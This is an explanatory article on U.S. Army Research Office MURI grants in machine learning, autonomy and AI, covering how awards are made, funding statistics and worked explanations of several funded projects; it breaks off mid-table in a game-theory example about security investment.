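# Army Research Office MURI awards in machine learning, autonomy and artificial intelligence

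## What is a MURI award, and how does the Army Research Office make one?

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) is a United States defense program that pays teams of university researchers, usually for five years, to do basic research on problems that the military's research offices choose. The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) began the program in 1985. The Army Research Office (ARO), the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) run it jointly. Researchers also call a single award "a MURI".

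ARO funds outside basic research for the Army. It is part of the Army Research Laboratory, is based in Research Triangle Park, North Carolina, and manages the Army's share of MURI, according to the U.S. Army's *Army awards grants to seven academic teams*.

MURI complements the Department's basic-research grants to single investigators. A MURI award goes to a team that spans more than one discipline and often several universities, on the reasoning that some problems need expertise that no single campus has. One researcher, the principal investigator, is responsible for the whole project. That person's university, the lead university, holds the award and passes money to its partners. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2023 Research Funding Awards* credits the program with advances in cold-atom methods for quantum sensing and in the physics of landmine detection.

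MURI money comes from a basic-research appropriation, so ARO can spend it only on basic research. The Department defines this as systematic study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". That would include a theory of how a group of robots could divide up a task, but not a prototype of the robots. The distinction is less clear in practice, because every team must also describe how its work could affect military capabilities, and reviewers take that into account.

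### From topic to grant

The competition for fiscal year (FY) 2026 shows how an award is made. FY2026 ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, as a US fiscal year is named for the year in which it ends. In March 2025 the three offices published a joint call, the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program*, with 22 research topics. Eight were ARO's, ranging from signaling in fungal networks to the design of hardware that computes with light.

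Each topic has a topic chief, a government scientist who writes the topic description and answers bidders' technical questions. Teams may propose approaches that the description does not mention. The topic chief also reads the first submissions, chairs any panel that evaluates them and helps judge the full proposals. This gives one person considerable influence over a field's funding, though the topic chief does not make the final decision.

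Teams could first submit a white paper of up to four pages by 2 May 2025. It describes the research problem, the technical approach, the possible military impact, the team and its management plan, and a summary of costs. The topic chief, alone or with a panel, judges its scientific merit, its potential to advance understanding of the topic and its likely interest to the Department. The offices planned to reply by 13 June with informal advice on whether to write a full proposal. Topic chiefs occasionally suggest that a team find different partners. White papers are optional, but the Office of Naval Research strongly recommends them in the call because they save teams from writing long proposals that have little chance of success.

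Full proposals were due on 5 September 2025. The technical part may run to 25 pages, covering the research plan, its management and the principal investigator's qualifications. Reviewers apply seven criteria:

- the scientific and technical merit of the research;
- its potential, if it succeeds, to advance fundamental understanding of the topic;
- its relevance to the Department and its mission;
- the qualifications and availability of the investigators;
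- the adequacy of facilities and equipment;
- the impact of links with other organizations doing related work, in particular defense laboratories and industry;
- the realism of the cost.

The topic chief and other government scientists evaluate the science, and government business staff then examine the budget. Outside experts may advise them after signing non-disclosure and conflict-of-interest statements, but only government personnel choose the winners. The panels send their findings to senior defense officials, who recommend what to fund. They can also recommend paying for only part of a proposal, for instance because money is short or two proposals overlap. The principal investigator and the government then agree on the changes.

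A team that passes the scientific review must also pass two checks. In a security review, officials examine the disclosed affiliations and funding of everyone who contributes substantively to the project, looking for ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Grants staff check the costs, whether the university is fit to run the project, and whether funds are available. The three offices expected to notify winners in January 2026 and start the grants on 1 May 2026, about fourteen months after they published the topics. Five years of work would run into 2031.

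ARO may make a MURI award as either a grant or a cooperative agreement, while ONR and AFOSR award only grants. Legally, the government expects to be substantially involved in the research under a cooperative agreement but not under a grant. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the offices attribute much of the program's success to "close management" by their program officers, whichever type of award is used.

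### Who may take the money, and who may publish

Only US universities with degree programs in science or engineering may apply, including the Department's own institutions of higher education. A university may submit any number of proposals. Companies, defense laboratories, federally funded research centers and foreign organizations may work on a project, but they may not receive MURI money, either directly or through the lead university.

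The rule follows from the program's purpose of supporting university research. A company's participation can still help a bid without MURI funding, because links with industry and defense laboratories are one of the seven criteria. A partner that needs funding to join may attach its own separate proposal. The topic chief evaluates that proposal by the same criteria, and any money for it must come from outside MURI.

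MURI teams can generally publish their results in ordinary journals and conference proceedings. The Department pays for MURI research from its basic-research budget, so the work counts as "contracted fundamental research". Under the policy in the Office of Naval Research call, the Department does not restrict the conduct or reporting of such research when it is unclassified, unless a statute, regulation or executive order requires it to. Papers usually include a grant acknowledgement naming the awards that paid for the work, so readers can connect a result with a particular MURI.

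Research plans are harder for the public to see than results. Each applicant must supply an abstract that the government can release, but the offices treat the proposals as sensitive competitive information. Where ARO uses a cooperative agreement, the law also exempts properly marked proposals from freedom-of-information requests for five years, the length of a typical project.

### What an award is worth, and the odds of winning one

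ARO's awards have grown in cash terms. From FY2019 to FY2021, ARO typically paid $1.25 million a year for three years, with an option for two more. The U.S. Army gave these terms for its FY2021 teams. A project would therefore receive $3.75 million over the first three years, and $6.25 million in total if it ran the full five.

ARO's FY2026 topics allow up to $1.5 million a year for five years, or $7.5 million in total, for a team of at most six faculty members. This is a 20% increase, not adjusted for inflation. Split evenly among six professors, it comes to $250,000 each per year, which is enough for a small group of students and postdoctoral researchers but modest compared with the cost of training a large commercial AI model.

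The Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2024) allowed teams on six topics, two of them ARO's, to request an additional $1.5 million over five years for members at historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. The overview of the FY2026 call does not include this offer.

Across all three offices, the plan was to commit about $200 million to new FY2025 awards and about $170 million to new FY2026 awards. Both sums cover the full five years of the grants and depended on later appropriations by Congress. The Department announced the following amounts for four competitions, again for the three offices together.

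| Fiscal year | Awards | Universities and colleges | Total | Total divided by awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 57 | $179 million | $7.2 million |
| 2023 | 31 | 61 | $220 million | $7.1 million |
| 2024 | 30 | 73 | $221 million | $7.4 million |
| 2026 | 20 | 57 | $150 million | $7.5 million |

The FY2021 row comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards* (2021), the FY2023 row from the Department's release on that year's awards, and the FY2024 row from the Department of Defense (2024). The FY2026 row comes from Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026), which reproduces the Department's announcement.

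ARO makes a minority of these awards. The U.S. Army's *Army awards grants to eight universities to tackle modernization challenges* reports that ARO backed eight teams in FY2020. In FY2021 it backed seven of the 25. If each of the seven received the typical $6.25 million, ARO's share of the FY2021 total was about $44 million, or a quarter.

Few applicants win a MURI award. For FY2023, the three offices received 259 white papers. Reviewers narrowed the field to 90 full proposals and chose 31 winners. About 12% of the white papers and 34% of the full proposals led to an award. The awards came from 24 topics, so at least one topic had more than one winner. The offices may fund several proposals on a topic, or none.

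The competition was much harder by FY2026 than in FY2023. Teams submitted 451 white papers, 74% more than in FY2023, while the number of awards fell by about a third, to 20. Only 4.4% of the white papers led to an award. Much of the change came at the white-paper stage. The number of full proposals was equal to 35% of the number of white papers in FY2023 but only 16% in FY2026, when most teams got no further than the four-page white paper. Of the full proposals submitted in FY2026, 27% won awards. These figures combine the three offices, and ARO's own rate may differ.

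### Where the latest competitions stand

The Department normally announces MURI winners in February or March. It announced the FY2026 awards on 29 October 2026, nine months after the offices had expected to notify winners and four weeks after the fiscal year ended. The awards totaled $150 million, $20 million less than planned. There were 20 awards for 22 published topics, so at least two topics had no winner. The announcement, as reproduced by Newsroom America, has no breakdown by office, so it does not show how many of the 20 teams are ARO's.

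The status of the FY2025 competition is less clear. The call opened in March 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *The FY2025 MURI FOA is Now Open!* (2024), and the offices planned to choose winners by 1 February 2025 and start the grants that May. No joint announcement of the winners appears to have followed. The department's list of basic-research award news has entries for the FY2023 and FY2024 winners and none for FY2025, but its newest entry dates from November 2024, before the planned selection, so the missing entry is weak evidence that no announcement was made.

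There is better evidence that at least some FY2025 awards went ahead. Rice University's *Rice joins national team studying how energy moves through materials* reports a five-year ONR award of up to $7.5 million for a team led by the University of Iowa. The project is on how energy moves through energetic materials as a reaction begins, which closely matches one of ONR's FY2025 topics. This suggests that ONR made awards, but it doesn't show what ARO did with its own eight topics.

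As of early December 2026, no call for an FY2027 MURI competition appears to be open. The two previous calls came out in March of the year before the planned start, so on that schedule this one would have come out in March 2026. The wider program is still running, since the three offices have opened a competition for research equipment under the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Department of War (DoW) Defense University Research Instrumentation* notice. Defense grant-making ran into delays during 2026. AFOSR closed its general call for research proposals on 23 March for a mandatory federal review, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *2027 Department of War (DoW) Defense University Research Instrumentation Program (DURIP)*. It is not known whether the same review has delayed MURI.

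### Machine learning, reinforcement learning and agents

Machine learning means building programs that derive their behavior from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself to get more reward over time. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a drone, a piece of software or a person.

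## What has ARO paid for in machine learning and machine reasoning?

The table lists nine ARO awards, begun between FY2015 and FY2023, on machine learning, machine reasoning or closely related topics. Some long titles are shortened.

| Fiscal year | Topic | Project | Lead university | Principal investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Noncommutativity in Interdependent Multimodal Data Analysis | – | University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign | Rayadurgam Srikant (at first Negar Kiyavash) |
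| 2016 | Closed-Loop Multisensory Brain-Computer Interface for Enhanced Decision Accuracy | – | University of Southern California | Maryam Shanechi |
| 2017 | Semantic Information Pursuit for Multimodal Data Analysis | – | Johns Hopkins University | René Vidal |
| 2017 | Data-Driven Operator Theoretic Schemes to Prediction, Inference, and Control of Systems | – | University of California, Santa Barbara | Igor Mezić |
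| 2020 | Adaptive and Adversarial Machine Learning | Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation against Adversarial Attacks | University of Pennsylvania | Insup Lee |
| 2020 | Mathematical Intelligence: Machines with More Fundamental Capabilities | Toward Mathematical Intelligence and Certifiable Automated Reasoning | Harvard University | Arthur Jaffe |
| 2021 | Glial cells and reinforcement learning | Rethinking Reinforcement Learning with Astrocyte-Neuron Computations | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Mriganka Sur |
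| 2021 | Glial cells and reinforcement learning | Neuro-Glial Dynamics for Robust Non-Markovian Learning | Washington University in St. Louis | ShiNung Ching |
| 2023 | Neuro-Inspired Distributed Deep Learning | A Framework for Universal Generalization via Memory Based Computation | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Pulkit Agrawal |

The Army Research Office's *ARO in Review 2018* (2019) lists each of the four oldest awards by title and describes what the teams intended to do. For later years, the Department's lists of winners give titles, institutions and names. These documents give more information about plans than about results.

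There is no row for FY2022. None of the seven topics ARO offered that year has a title about machine learning (Department of Defense, 2021). The closest is on the neurobiology of mental fatigue.

Much of this work addresses the practical problem that a military system may have to learn from few examples, in conditions nobody recorded in advance. ARO has repeatedly looked to mathematics or biology for ways to make up for the missing data.

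### Choosing what to measure

Vidal's team at Johns Hopkins set out to analyze several kinds of data together, including text, images, video, and data from cellphones and body-worn cameras. Its plan included a method called information pursuit, in which a program starts with a probability model of a scene, finds the piece of evidence that would most reduce uncertainty about the scene, obtains it, updates the model and repeats.

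For example, suppose a photograph shows a kitchen, an office, a street or a park, each with probability 1/4. The uncertainty, or entropy, is −Σ p log₂ p, or 2 bits. A perfect indoor/outdoor detector always leaves two equally likely places, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so its answer removes 1 bit.

A perfect stove detector identifies the place if it finds a stove, which happens only a quarter of the time. Otherwise three places remain, with an uncertainty of 1.58 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58, or 1.19 bits, so the stove detector is worth 0.81 bits. The program should therefore run the indoor/outdoor detector first. But if that detector were wrong one time in ten, it would be worth only 0.53 bits, and the program should run the stove detector first.

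The method produces a sequence of questions and answers that a person can follow. Its weakness is that a program with a poor probability model will look for the wrong evidence. Choosing the best question at each step also doesn't guarantee the shortest sequence.

The Johns Hopkins team also planned to develop summaries of data that keep what a task needs and discard irrelevant variation, ways to adapt when new data differ from the old, and algorithms with proofs that they reach the best possible solution. Such proofs are hard to obtain for the problems the team had in mind, because an algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

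The Illinois award, two years earlier, funded research on noncommutative operations, which give different results depending on their order. For example, rounding 1.4 and then doubling gives 2, while doubling first and then rounding gives 3. In a sensor network, an early reading may determine where the next sensor points, and therefore what the network can observe.

The Illinois team planned to develop measures of information that take order into account. It also wanted to know when choosing measurements one at a time works better than taking a random set chosen in advance. That question bears directly on information pursuit, which needs extra computation at every step to choose its measurements. The planned tests included recognizing human actions and pooling judgments through a network of brain-machine interfaces.

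Mezić's team at Santa Barbara worked on predicting and controlling systems that change over time, whether or not their equations are known. The team proposed to use the Koopman operator, a mathematical tool that can describe a nonlinear system by linear rules if it tracks enough quantities. Suppose that at each step x falls to half its value, while y becomes y/3 + x². The squared term makes the system nonlinear. But x² falls to a quarter of its value, so a program that tracks x, y and x² as separate quantities needs only linear rules.

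Few real systems are this simple, and many would need infinitely many quantities. For those, a program must find a useful finite set from data. The team planned to prove that these approximations converge to the right answer as the set grows, and to apply the theory to problems such as turbulence and monitoring computer networks.

### A brain-signal algorithm

In its statement on the FY2021 awards, the U.S. Army credits a recent MURI with a machine learning algorithm that isolates and decodes the patterns in brain signals related to a particular behavior. Isolating them is useful because a recording of brain activity mixes signals about many things, and the strongest patterns may have nothing to do with the behavior of interest. The Army describes the algorithm as a first step toward brain-machine interfaces that restore lost function to people with neurological and mental disorders. It also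 says the algorithm could give soldiers feedback based on their behavior.

The Army does not name the MURI or give any accuracy figures. Shanechi's project at Southern California is a plausible match. According to the Army Research Office, her team planned to record a person's neural, physiological and behavioral data, decode states such as attention, and adjust the sights and sounds the person receives in response. The team also planned experiments with rodents, monkeys and humans. The match is unconfirmed, because the project's stated purpose was more accurate decisions, while the Army emphasizes a medical use.

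### Inputs designed to fool a learning system

In the FY2020 call from the Department of Defense (2019), ARO asked for machine learning that keeps working when someone tries to make it fail. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, to make a trained system produce the wrong output.

Many small changes to an image can add up to change a classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01, adds up the results and reports a vehicle if the total is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the total. Each shift lowers the total by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1, which may be enough to reverse the answer. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the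 total by about 0.01.

ARO's topic also covered corrupted training data and conditions absent from the training data, such as poor lighting. ARO called the usual remedy, collecting more data, "a non-starter" for the Department. It pointed to how people use context and memory to read a misspelled sentence or recognize an object in dim light. It said that "adults are too complicated" and suggested drawing on theories of how children learn.

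ARO also wanted predictable behavior, with mathematical bounds on performance. These aims are hard to combine. A bound applies only under a precise assumption about the attacker, such as that no pixel value changes by more than 0.01, and it tends to be difficult to prove bounds for systems modeled on the brain.

Lee's team at Pennsylvania won the award, according to the Department of Defense's *FY2020 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* list. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia appears to be a partner, which would fit ARO's interest in childhood learning. ARO also invited teams to include Australian universities, whose government would pay for their part.

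The project's title refers to "lifelong adaptation", meaning that a system keeps learning after its first training. Because such a system learns from whatever it encounters, attackers have more opportunities to corrupt its training. The system may also lose old skills as it gains new ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A model can forget an old task when it is fine-tuned, or trained further, on a new one. For example, a model with a single adjustable weight, w, might have an error of (w − 1)² on the old task and (w − 3)² on the new one. Training on the new task alone moves w from 1 to 3 and raises the old task's error from 0 to 4. Training on both tasks gives w = 2, with an error of 1 on each. A large network has many more weights, so it often has many settings that solve the new task. Some of these also preserve the old skill, but finding one without keeping all the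 old data is difficult.

### Glial cells and working memory

In its FY2021 topic, ARO looked for new ideas about reinforcement learning in glia, the cells of the nervous system that are not neurons. Astrocytes, one type of glial cell, contact many connections between neurons and generally signal more slowly than neurons.

A slow signal could be useful because rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. A learning program can handle the delay by keeping a fading record of recent actions. If the record keeps 90% of its strength at each step, an action taken ten steps before the reward still gets 35% of the full credit. If it keeps only half, the action gets 0.1%. But a slower fade also gives more credit to irrelevant actions taken along the way.

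Sur's project, with partners at the University of Minnesota and the California Institute of Technology, aimed to rethink reinforcement learning around the joint computations of astrocytes and neurons. It is one of the seven ARO projects in the Department of Defense's *FY2021 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* list. Ching's project and three other ARO projects appear in a separate Department of Defense list with the same title, bringing ARO's FY2021 total to eleven.

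Ching's title refers to "non-Markovian" learning. Standard reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, which means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. That assumption fails for a robot at a junction where the correct turn depends on a sign it passed a minute earlier. The junction looks the same whatever the sign showed, so the robot has to remember the sign.

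The FY2023 topic centered on memory. In the Department of Defense (2022) call, ARO acknowledged the "remarkable" results of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, but argued that these networks generalized poorly to related tasks and remained vulnerable to adversarial attack. It asked for designs inspired by working memory, the brain's short-term store for information in use. The resulting system should perform well with limited training data, even when some labels are unreliable and the data come from an unfamiliar setting.

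Agrawal's team won an award for its plan for "universal generalization" through memory, according to the Department of Defense's *FY2023 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* list. The partners are the University of California, Berkeley, and Harvard. In general, a program with a separate memory can store a new example at once and look it up later without changing the weights that hold its older skills. This reduces forgetting, but the program must still identify which memories are relevant to a new case.

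No learning method can be literally "universal". Averaged over all possible problems, every method predicts unseen cases equally well, so one that does well on real problems must rely on some assumption about what those problems have in common. The scientific question is whether the brain's use of memory supplies a good assumption.

ARO's complaint about generalization has also become dated since 2022, because large language models now handle many tasks that nobody specifically trained them to do. But they gained much of that ability from more data and computing power, so their success does not show what to do when data are scarce.

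### Reasoning that a machine can check

ARO's other FY2020 award in this area was for machines that reason mathematically. ARO noted that programs contain errors, which multiply as programs become more complex. It argued that where no error is tolerable, machines should generate programs in a way that guarantees they are correct.

The proposed foundation was a set of correspondences between logic, computing, physics and topology, the study of properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. A proposition in logic corresponds to a data type in computing, and a proof corresponds to a program. For example, a program that receives a proof of A and a proof of B as a pair and returns them in reverse order is itself a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A". A computer can check the proof by checking that the program accepts and returns the right types of data.

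ARO wanted to extend this approach to quantum systems by using category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects through the relations between them. Under the broad title "Mathematical Intelligence", it sought a team to develop logical deduction for quantum field theories, use it in quantum information processing, and make it a basis for "certifiable automated reasoning". The suggested research areas included a language for describing quantum protocols and verifying that they are correct. Jaffe's team at Harvard won with a project that was to run from theoretical foundations to "experimental realization".

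AI has since produced checked mathematics by another route. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, on 23 November 2026. The proofs show that the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

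These proofs achieve part of what ARO wanted in 2020, since machines generated the reasoning and another program can certify it. They have no apparent link to the Harvard award. Lean dates from 2013, and the idea of treating proofs as programs is decades older. The models came from two AI companies, not from a project in quantum field theory.

In the same FY2020 competition, AFOSR made a more closely related award to a project led by Michael Shulman on homotopy type theory, a variant of the kind of logic on which Lean is built. This similarity is not evidence that Shulman's project contributed to the 2026 proofs either.

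### Quantum data, shared concepts and optical hardware

For FY2025, ARO asked for work on quantum machine learning, which uses quantum systems to find patterns in data. In the call, which the Office of Naval Research issued, ARO cited theoretical work suggesting that quantum methods could, under certain conditions, need exponentially less training data than ordinary ones.

Getting ordinary data into a quantum system is a serious obstacle. The state of 30 quantum bits has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, numerical components. Loading that many arbitrary numbers one at a time takes about as many steps, which could cancel any later gain in speed. ARO therefore proposed to start with quantum sensors, whose output is already in quantum form. Winning teams would also have to work out which kinds of data benefit from quantum processing, and they might find that few do.

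A second FY2025 topic continued the work on neurons and astrocytes. ARO sought ways to pass signals in both directions between living networks of more than 10,000 cultured cells and artificial neural networks. Living networks adapt well and use little energy, while artificial ones process far more data. Researchers lack a common code that would let the two exchange information.

The FY2026 call from the Office of Naval Research includes an ARO topic on a similar problem among machines. In federated learning, a central computer sends a model to many devices, each device trains it further on its own data, and the central computer combines the updates. Combining them becomes difficult when one device has a camera and another has a microphone, because their data and internal representations don't match.

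ARO proposed a shared ontology, a formal scheme of concepts and the relations between them. If a camera reported a truck and a microphone reported an engine, the system could then treat both as evidence of one vehicle. The scheme would have to accept types of data that nobody had planned for and balance properties that can conflict. For example, a compact message uses less bandwidth but may leave out details that another device needs.

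Another FY2026 topic, Optimized Photonic Inference Systems, focuses on hardware rather than on how systems learn. The hardware uses light for inference, which means running a trained model.

ARO does not appear to have named winners for any of these four topics. Either of the two FY2026 topics could be among those that produced no award.

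## What has ARO paid for in autonomous systems and groups of agents?

The table lists nine ARO awards, begun between FY2017 and FY2024, on robots, groups of interacting agents, or people and machines that make decisions together. Some titles are shortened.

| Fiscal year | Topic | Project | Lead university | Principal investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Realizing Cyber Inception: Personalized Deception for Cyber Defense | – | University of Southern California | Milind Tambe |
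| 2018 | Embodied Learning and Control | Science of Embodied Innovation, Learning and Control | University of Pennsylvania | Daniel Koditschek |
| 2018 | Network Games | Multiscale Network Games of Collusion and Competition | University of Michigan | Mingyan Liu |
| 2019 | Emergent Computation and Self-Organized Adaptation | Formal Foundations of Algorithmic Matter and Emergent Computation | Georgia Institute of Technology | Dana Randall |
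| 2019 | Unified Decision Theory | Foundations of Decision Making with Behavioral and Computational Constraints | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Ali Jadbabaie |
| 2020 | Information Exchange Network Dynamics | A Multimodal Approach to Network Information Dynamics | University of Illinois | Cedric Langbort |
| 2021 | Cyber Autonomy | Cohesive and Robust Human-Bot Cybersecurity Teams | University of Wisconsin | Somesh Jha |
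| 2021 | Cyber Autonomy | Autonomy in Cyberspace through Robot Learning and Man-Bot Teaming | University of California, San Diego | Farinaz Koushanfar |
| 2024 | Synchronization in Natural and Engineered Systems | From Synchronized Oscillations to Neural Computing, Communication, and Adaptation | University of California, Santa Barbara | Francesco Bullo |

The Army Research Office review for FY2018 also lists three older awards on related subjects: the control of complex networks (FY2013), adaptive cyber defense (FY2013), and the network science of teams (FY2015).

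The table has no row for FY2022 because none of ARO's seven topics in that year's Department of Defense call was about agents or autonomy. A project on teams of people and robots won a MURI award that year, but ONR sponsors it, as Shultz reports in *UC San Diego Researchers Win Big in 2022 Department of Defense* (2022).

### Robots that gather without a controller

Very small robots could be useful in medicine, but they have little room for a processor, a radio or memory. Randall's project studies how a large group of these simple robots could still do a job together. Its partners are MIT, Northwestern and Arizona State, according to the Department of Defense's *FY2019 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* list.

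One result is a method for making robots gather or scatter without central control. In *Programming Active Cohesive Granular Matter with Mechanically Induced Phase Changes*, Li, Dutta and colleagues (2020) began with a mathematical model and then built robots that approximate it. Randall is an author, and the paper acknowledges a 2019 MURI grant and several National Science Foundation grants.

In the model, particles sit on the points of a triangular grid. At each step, a computer picks a particle at random and then one of the six points next to it. If that point is empty, the particle moves there with probability λ⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of neighbors the particle currently has and λ sets the strength of attraction. With λ = 6, a particle with one neighbor makes the move one time in 6, and a particle with three neighbors makes it one time in 216.

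In the long run, the probability of any particular arrangement is proportional to λᴱ, where E is the number of neighboring pairs. The proof compares each move with its reverse. If a particle moves from a point with n neighbors to one with m, the forward probability divided by the backward probability is λ⁻ⁿ/λ⁻ᵐ, or λᵐ⁻ⁿ. The move changes E by m − n, so λᴱ changes by the same factor.

Each extra pair therefore makes an arrangement λ times as likely. But there are far more scattered arrangements than compact ones, so a weak attraction isn't enough to form a cluster. Li and colleagues proved that a large enough group in a bounded area will almost certainly form a compact cluster if λ is above 5.66, and will almost certainly stay dispersed if λ is between 0.98 and 1.02.

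The proof does not cover values between 1.02 and 5.66. The researchers estimated that the change occurs at about 1.33 by comparing their model with an equation for mixtures that separate. That estimate seems rough, because the group was still dispersed at 1.5 in their simulation of 400 particles.

Each robot is a 60-gram disc 6 cm across. A vibrating motor on toothbrush bristles drives it in rough circles at about 5 cm per second. Magnets around the rim turn freely so that any two robots attract each other, and a robot with more neighbors is harder to shake loose. The magnets thus replace the formula, and the robots need no communication or computing to gather.

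In experiments, a group of 30 robots stayed dispersed when their magnets had a pull equal to the weight of 5 grams, but formed a large cluster when the pull was 19 grams. Simulations showed the same abrupt change. The results did not fully match the model, which predicts that a cluster's perimeter grows as the square root of its size, so a cluster 100 times larger would have a perimeter 10 times longer. At the growth rate found in simulations of 400 robots, the perimeter would be about 21 times longer. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the arena's walls and partly to the robots' circular paths.

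A cluster can also push objects. Over 12 minutes, strongly magnetic groups moved a 60-gram box a median of 7.9 cm, compared with 0.9 cm for weakly magnetic ones. In simulations, strongly attracted groups pushed the object to the edge of the arena in 76 of 100 runs, and weakly attracted groups did so in 7. In the other 24 runs with strong attraction, the robots formed a cluster that never touched the object. Temporarily turning off the attraction, so that the cluster broke up and re-formed, led to success in 15–20% more of the simulations.

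The box moved little more than the width of one robot, and nothing in the design determines its direction. The more useful finding may be that the robots need little extra hardware to improve. When the researchers added a simple contact sensor that cut a robot's motor speed by about 70% under pressure, groups of ten weakly magnetic robots clustered more tightly, because a slow robot is less likely to break away.

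### Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning

A second result linked to the same grant is a way for a robot to gather more varied experience as it learns. Most machine learning methods assume that data points are independent, but a robot's are not, because its position depends heavily on where it was a moment ago. In *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023) developed a method that reduces this dependence. The paper, from Murphey's group at Northwestern, also acknowledges an ONR grant.

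Berrueta and colleagues reward a robot for reaching a variety of states. The usual approach, maximum entropy reinforcement learning, instead gives an agent extra reward for acting randomly, but random actions don't always lead to varied experience. If a robot's left wheel barely turns, random commands will mostly send it in circles.

They first worked out which paths would be most random for an agent that must move continuously and cannot jump from place to place. The answer is diffusion, the kind of motion by which a drop of ink spreads through water. The learning program then looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns reward while keeping the agent's paths close to diffusion. In the version they tested, it looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of

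Σₜ [ r(xₜ, uₜ) + (α/2) log det C(xₜ) ].

Here r is the reward for taking action u in state x at time t. The matrix C measures how widely, and in which directions, the agent's state varies over a short period after xₜ. Its determinant, det C, is large only if the state varies in every direction. The number α sets how much exploration counts relative to the task.

For example, suppose an agent on a flat surface has a variance of 4 from front to back and 0.01 from side to side, and the two are independent. The determinant is 0.04 and its natural logarithm is −3.2. An agent with a variance of 1 in each direction has a determinant of 1 and a logarithm of 0. The second agent gets the higher score even though its total variance is about half as large.

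The researchers compared their method with two others in simulation, training each from 10 random starting points. Soft actor-critic learns a policy directly, while NN-MPPI learns a model of how the agent moves and uses it to plan. The new method differs from NN-MPPI only in its added exploration term, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that term.

In a simple task, a point had to reach a goal while the researchers made sideways movement harder and harder. NN-MPPI and soft actor-critic both eventually failed, but the new method kept working. In another task, a three-part swimmer with two motorized joints had to go as fast as possible. With a light tail, the new method performed almost identically from all 10 starting points. NN-MPPI did well on average but varied widely, and soft actor-critic still did poorly after a million steps. With a heavy tail, only the new method succeeded.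 It also did better on the heavy-tailed swimmer after training on the light-tailed one than after training on the heavy-tailed one.

Berrueta and colleagues also proved that an agent using their method can learn in one continuous attempt what it could learn from many separate ones. This would matter for a robot in the field, where nobody can reset it after each mistake. But the theorem makes strong assumptions. Some algorithm must be able to find a nearly optimal policy for the task efficiently, and the agent must always be able to recover from where its actions take it. The result also applies only in the long run.

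A simulated four-legged "ant" violated the last condition, because it could flip onto its back and stay there. The method still beat both rivals when the ant had a single attempt, but its results varied more. With many attempts, it did no better than NN-MPPI. A real robot can also fall or break, so the ant may be the more realistic test. The method also needs tuning. Raising α from 1 to 100 improved the swimmer's performance, but higher values made it explore at the expense of the task, and the researchers say this threshold is generally hard to predict.

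### Designing the body, and keeping time

Koditschek's project, with partners at Berkeley, Johns Hopkins and Illinois, also studies how to design the robot's body, which Berrueta's method takes as given. The partners appear in the Department of Defense's *FY2018 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* list.

A running robot has to move energy to its limbs and information from its sensors, and it has little time for either. A robot that runs at 3 meters per second and takes 50 milliseconds to react travels 15 cm before it responds to a hole. A springy leg starts to respond at once without calculation. According to the Army Research Office, the team planned to study how the shape of limbs and the placement of motors and sensors could make these transfers more effective, and how a robot could adapt its model of the world as it moves. The long-term aim is agile machines that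 can cross any terrain. The review dates from the year the project began, so it contains no results.

Samuel Stanton, the ARO program manager who wrote this topic, also co-managed Mezić's award on predicting and controlling changing systems.

Bullo's project concerns synchronization, in which separate rhythms fall into step, as those of flashing fireflies or generators on a power grid do. Synchronization depends on how different the rhythms are and how strongly they influence each other. In a standard model of two oscillators, the gap φ between their phases changes at the rate d − K sin φ, where d is the difference between their natural speeds and K is the strength of the coupling. If d is 0.5 and K is 1, the gap settles at 30 degrees, where sin φ is 0.5. If K is 0.4, K sin φ is always less than d, so the gap keeps growing.

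The project's title refers to "neural computing", which suggests that the team wants to use synchronized rhythms to process information as well as to coordinate machines. The project has five partner universities, including MIT and Pennsylvania, according to the Department of Defense's *FY2024 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* list.

### Games, and why firms underinvest in security

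People and organizations have interests of their own, unlike robots in a cluster. In mathematics, a game consists of a set of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own.

In this example, two firms share customer data. A firm that doesn't protect its network will suffer a breach that costs $10 million, of which it bears $6 million and the other firm $4 million. Protection costs $7 million and prevents the breach. The table shows what each firm loses, in millions of dollars.

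| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | A loses 7, B loses 7 | A loses 11, B loses 6 |
| A does not invest | A loses 6, B loses 11 | A loses 10, B loses 10 |

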